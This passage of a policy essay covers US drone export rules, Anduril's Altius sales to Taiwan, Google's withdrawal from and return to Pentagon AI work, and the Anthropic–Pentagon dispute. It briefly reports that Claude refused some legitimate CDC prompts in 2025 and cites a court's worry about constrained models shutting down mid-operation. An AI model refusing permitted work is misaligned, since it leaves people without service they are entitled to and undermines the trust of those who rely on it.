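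Neither the old reading nor the new one depends on whether a drone is autonomous. Human crews fly the MQ-9 by remote control and choose its targets, yet it fell under the strictest category because of its size. A small drone that chose its own targets would not have faced the presumption of refusal.

In February 2026, a broader executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Trump, 2026), directed officials to draw up a catalog of weapons that allies should be encouraged to buy. The order gives priority to partners that have invested in their own defense, that matter to American military plans because of their role or location, or that contribute to America's economic security. It also uses foreign sales to bring in "nontraditional defense companies", a group that includes Anduril. It calls the process for approving resales "onerous" and requires a plan to reduce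 it. A stricter provision requires the Pentagon to set clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring after delivery.

The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders U.S. Arms Transfer Priorities* objects that the executive order puts commercial aims ahead of strategic ones. JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’* points out that the underlying statute has not changed, so large sales still go to Congress and buyers still need permission to resell.

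The looser rules may not favor the customers Luckey has in mind. Ukraine is the clearest case of a country willing to fight for itself, but Reuters also reported in its article on the Saudi drones that Washington had not been selling or donating large drones to Kyiv, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

### Anduril's drones for Taiwan

Taiwan has bought Anduril's Altius, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. On June 18, 2024, the State Department approved a possible government-to-government sale of up to 291 of the Altius 600M-V model, with launchers, ground stations, spares and training. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's notice, *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024), puts the estimated cost at $300 million, a ceiling that works out to about $1 million a drone with everything included. Breaking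 Defense (2024) noted that lawmakers could have tried to block the sale, but Taiwan has support in both parties.

The notice covers details as minor as battery chargers and transport trailers, but not whether a person must approve each attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Taiwan With Attack Drones* quotes Anduril's advertising that the drone "has demonstrated autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition, and collaborative teaming", and adds that one operator can control several at once. Whether Taiwan has bought an autonomous weapon depends on which functions it received and how it uses them, which the public documents don't show.

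Deliveries began in August 2025 and finished seven months later, according to *Anduril completes delivery of Altius 600M Loitering Munitions to Taiwan* (Overell, 2026). The last delivery came less than two years after the notice, which is quick for foreign arms sales. Taiwan's backlog of American weapons on order reached about $32 billion when the administration announced another $11 billion of sales in December 2025, according to *Trump Administration Notifies Congress of $11 Billion in New Taiwan Arms Sales* (Gomez and O'Connor). Anduril has at least delivered on time, as Luckey says a good store should.

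The December package included more Altius drones, both the 600 and the larger 700M, for an estimated $1.1 billion (Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2025)). In August 2026, Taiwan's defense ministry announced a contract with Anduril for more than 2,000 drones at NT$26.9 billion, somewhat less than $1 billion (Epoch Times Taiwan's *台美簽署269億元發價書 逾2千架無人機將來台* (2026)). Two weeks later, the ministry faced criticism in the local press for leaving out the chargers (Epoch Times Taiwan's *269億買ALTIUS竟缺充電器 立委：電池將改台灣製* (2026)).

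China retaliated after each round. It sanctioned Anduril in July 2024, according to WorldECR's *China retaliates over fresh US arms sale to Taiwan* (2024). In December 2025 it added Luckey himself, nine other executives and 20 companies. It froze any assets they had in China, forbade anyone there to deal with them and barred the executives from entering the country. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025) lists three firms that Anduril had acquired: Area-I, which developed the Altius, Blue Force Technologies, which designed the Fury, and Dive Technologies, which made undersea drones. Luckey jokes that China sanctioned him as a "radical separatist terrorist", but the decision doesn't use that phrase and cites the arms sales as the reason.

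Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) described the measures as largely symbolic, and they did not prevent a much bigger contract eight months later. Pressure on Washington has worked better. A further $14 billion package for Taiwan was already awaiting Trump's approval in May 2026, when he met Xi in Beijing and afterwards called it a "very good negotiating chip". ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the package was still on hold in late September, after the two men had met again.

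In Taipei that month, Luckey said the delay was hurting Anduril's business and holding up progress in other areas. But he declined to criticize Trump, saying the president's advisers were warning that China could cut off rare earths and hurt American consumers. "He has to weigh all of those things," Luckey said (*US defense firm Anduril says Taiwan arms sale delay affects business*, The Korea Herald, 2026). His restraint is to his credit, since the rule about letting the government decide was costing him money at the time. The delay also shows a weakness in the gun store, because a customer that depends on it can have its weapons held up for reasons unrelated to that customer.

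### Could export control replace a ban?

Neither Luckey nor Karp appears to have proposed export control as a substitute for a ban. Luckey accepts it as the law and as the democratic way to choose customers. His view that elected governments should decide might lead readers to conclude that someone already controls these weapons, which raises the question of how far export licensing could achieve what a ban would.

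Export controls could do some of what the proposed treaty is meant to do. Licensing already has officials who can refuse a sale and prosecutors who can charge a company for evading them, and the treaty has neither. A refusal can keep a weapon away from a government that would use it against its own people. In principle, the United States could also write the Red Cross's limits into a contract, for example by forbidding the buyer to use a drone against people or to let it attack without approval. The munitions list also covers some autonomous technology, such as flight-control systems that let armed drones coordinate their targeting as a swarm. But listing a technology only means that the seller needs permission, and the Altius notices contain no limit on the drones' autonomy.

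The larger gap in export control is that it applies only to weapons that leave the country, so it doesn't limit what the Pentagon buys or how American troops use it. If the Air Force wanted a drone that hunts people, export officials would have no say. Most of the governments that want a treaty are at least as worried about the great powers' own arsenals as about their exports.

American licensing also does not bind other countries' companies. Here Luckey's two arguments conflict. If buyers really can go to China or Russia, an American refusal often only changes the supplier, and strict American conditions on autonomy would send some customers to sellers who attach none. Only a rule shared by the main sellers would prevent that. The missile regime was an attempt at such a rule, but China never joined it, and the United States has loosened its own interpretation to compete. Buyers are also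 learning to make the weapons themselves. Kratos, another American drone maker, is seeking Washington's authorization for Taiwan to produce a strike drone that they developed jointly (Wu and Chin's *US defense firm planning local drone production* (2026)). Luckey signed an agreement in Taipei in June to develop drones and their key components with a government-sponsored research center (Taipei Times' *Research group to work with US defense firm on drone development* (2026)). Washington can refuse such projects at the start, but it has much less control once foreign manufacturers know how to make the weapons.

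General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, pressed for years for looser rules on drone exports. The evidence of lobbying by Anduril is thinner and concerns a sale, not the rules. Luckey said in Taipei that he had discussed arms for Taiwan with Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to Reuters in Chronicle.lu's *Defence Firm Anduril Says US Delay on Taiwan Arms Sales Affecting Its* (2026). It is not improper for a company to ask its government to approve a sale, and so far Trump has not done what Luckey wants. But few of the people Luckey would leave the decision to can put their case to all three men, and the February order instructs officials to draw up a plan for engaging with industry.

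## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and its return to military work

Google is the best-known American technology company to have sworn off weapons work. It left Project Maven, a Pentagon drone program, in 2018, promised not to build AI for weapons, dropped the promise in 2025 and signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. Luckey and Karp both criticize the 2018 decision, and both their companies have since worked on Maven.

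### Drone footage and the 2018 protest

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a small team to bring AI into military intelligence. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The team's first job was to build software that picks out objects in the footage, starting with 38 classes that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State, according to the US Department of Defense. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". He expected it to let analysts get through two or three times as much video, according to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative*.

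Google supplied programming kits for TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, according to Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*. Google's role was to help flag images for people to review. Google called this "non-offensive", which fairly described the software. But better analysis of drone video can also help the military aim drone strikes, which worried many employees.

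In April 2018, Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". The letter asked him to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". It had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and later more than 4,000. Dozens of employees resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Around the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it let the work lapse in 2019.

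### A narrower pledge than the employees wanted

On June 7, 2018, Google published AI principles that listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Another was technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

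The employees had asked Google to build no warfare technology at all, and the pledge fell far short of that. The weapons clause might not even have ruled out Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labeling drone video is to inform analysts. Under the principles, Google was also supposed to consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building something for a particular customer, a distinction that would become very important in 2026. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

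### Maven without Google

Palantir took over Google's part of Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google's exit did not obviously set the program back. The military had already used Maven's software against the Islamic State before the protest began, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. The Pentagon requested $221 million for Maven for fiscal 2020, the first full budget year after Google left, according to its budget sheet *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*.

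Maven has since grown from a tool for analyzing video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers find targets. According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, the Pentagon credits it with targeting support for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. The article also lists Anduril among the contractors. Maven reportedly still does not fire on targets it has chosen itself.

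The size of Palantir's gain is less certain. The Next Web puts its Maven business at $13 billion, but in May 2025 the Pentagon had set the main contract's ceiling at about $1.3 billion, so the larger figure may have a misplaced decimal point. Either amount is far larger than Google's original contract, which was worth a few million dollars.

### Why Google dropped the pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, including the clauses on weapons and surveillance. It replaced its principles with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It also promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Google itself judges whether a project meets these tests, which could allow it to develop a weapon.

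James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote *Responsible AI*, which announced the change without mentioning weapons. They noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and industry bodies had since published standards. Their main reason was a global competition for leadership in AI. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote. They added that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

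Manyika and Hassabis make a much milder argument than Karp and Luckey. Karp warns that hesitation over military AI "will be punished", and Luckey describes a lost war over Taiwan. Manyika and Hassabis name no enemy, predict no war and do not claim that democracies need autonomous weapons. That makes their statement easier to agree with but a poor explanation of what Google did. A country can lead in AI while one of its companies stays out of weapons, as the United States did from 2018 to 2025. Their reason explains the removal of the surveillance clause even less well, because it is hard to see why staying ahead would require democracies to use surveillance that violates international norms.

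The competition also predated the pledge. In July 2017, almost a year before Google made it, China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American market had changed more. OpenAI had started working with Anduril on drone defenses two months before Google's announcement, and US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Keeping the pledge would have left more business to Google's competitors than keeping it did in 2018.

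### The drone contest and the classified agreement

Even without the pledge, Google turned down some military work. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns commanders' spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. On February 11, 2026, it told the government that it was withdrawing. According to The Next Web, Google cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

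Gemini, Google's main AI model, became available on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform in December 2025, and in March Google extended AI agents to the department's three million personnel. In late April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Pichai not to allow the company's AI on classified networks, which the military uses for mission planning, intelligence analysis and targeting. They argued that Google could not see what happened on such networks, so the only way to be sure of avoiding harm was to accept no classified work. The next day Google confirmed that it had agreed to classified use.

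The agreement's lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also says that Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate" human oversight and control. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes experts who said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The contract doesn't define "appropriate", a problem it shares with the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons.

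The government can also ask Google to change Gemini's safety settings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's agreement gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI has published less of its contract, and the unpublished parts could weaken that guarantee.

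Google could withdraw from the drone contest and still sign this agreement because it treats custom weapons work differently from access to a general model. The distinction has some meaning because a working swarm controller needs engineers and testing that don't come with a general model. A DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that Gemini is too large and slow to run inside a drone. But The Next Web doubts that the distinction means much on a network Google cannot monitor. Gemini can still help officers on the ground draw up a list of targets without Google knowing. The researcher was more worried about the precedent, since the same terms could later apply to far more capable systems.

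### Management's defense and the resignations

Google's management said in an internal memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Nolan notes that Google could also point to the business risk of refusing and to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which have accepted similar terms. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That can be true only of the principles Google adopted in 2025.

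The employees had far less success than in 2018. Their letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the earlier total, from a workforce about twice as large. Some staff had not heard of it. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organize.

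Google has kept the agreement despite objections from DeepMind employees. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent it and publicly called it "shameful" before he left. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, used up her sick leave and holidays, and resigned in October. She also objected to Google's work for Israel's military, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

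### May a company limit military use?

Luckey said in March 2026 that decisions like Google's would give Silicon Valley executives "more foreign policy power than the president of the United States", as Angelo reported. The claim fits his view that elected governments should choose a weapon maker's customers, but it exaggerates what happened, since Google stopped selling one service, the Pentagon found another supplier and the president lost no power.

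Karp wrote in 2023 that engineers who build advertising software refuse to build software for the Marines, even though they owe their fortunes to the country the Marines protect. This is a reasonable moral appeal, but owing something to a country does not determine which of its military programs one must help with. Karp also exaggerated what Google had given up, calling it "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations", when in 2018 Google was helping to flag images for analysts. He acknowledged that Palantir had a stake in the debate but did not mention that it had taken over Google's work on Maven.

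Luckey's worry is more serious when the military already relies on a company's product, as it did with Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted them, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

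On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. He might instead treat Claude as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide it without restrictions.

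Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On August 27, Lin struck down one designation along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, ruling that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear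 the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling lets its contractors use Claude for unrelated work.

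The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's version of Claude or see how it was being used, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. These findings largely rule out Anthropic switching the model off, but a model can still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A general has good reason to avoid that risk by testing the model or choosing another one.

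Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to do that. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude. A supplier that declines some work and helps its customer switch to a competitor is not making foreign policy. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was also largely a judgment that its own product was not reliable enough.

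Anthropic's position on surveillance is harder to defend on those grounds. It argued partly that existing law had not kept up with what AI makes possible, so it was substituting its own judgment for that of Congress, which is what Luckey objects to. But the law's protection is indeed limited. The Fourth Amendment and several statutes seem to forbid mass surveillance of Americans, yet legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI assemble it into detailed profiles.

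A "lawful use" standard is not much stricter for autonomous weapons. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, but the Pentagon sets the main specific limits itself, so a lawful-use clause leaves many of the limits to the customer. One advantage of the clause over a company's restrictions is that if Congress passed the Senate committee's rules on supervising autonomous weapons, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company's AI it used, and nobody would have to renegotiate a contract.

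### What the withdrawal changed

There is little sign that Google's withdrawal slowed Maven. The program may have lost some months or some good engineers, but the military was already using the software, funding continued, and another company was willing to do the work. The protest had more effect on Google, which became wary of defense projects for several years. A company pledge can keep that company's engineers out of a program, which may be all that some signers wanted.

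After Google left Project Maven, Palantir stepped in because the US government still wanted the work done. Someone who thinks rivals will build AI weapons anyway might see this as proof that restraint is useless, but a treaty would bind the government itself. If the United States had agreed not to use a weapon, American companies could not have sold it to the Pentagon. The events at Google don't show whether China would keep the same promise.

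Treaties are also harder to drop than corporate pledges. Google ended its pledge with a blog post. A country that leaves the landmine treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Poland and its neighbors have shown that governments will still leave when they feel threatened, but they have to do it openly. The rules the Red Cross wants would probably have allowed Project Maven as it operated in 2018, because analysts decided what to do about the objects its software found.
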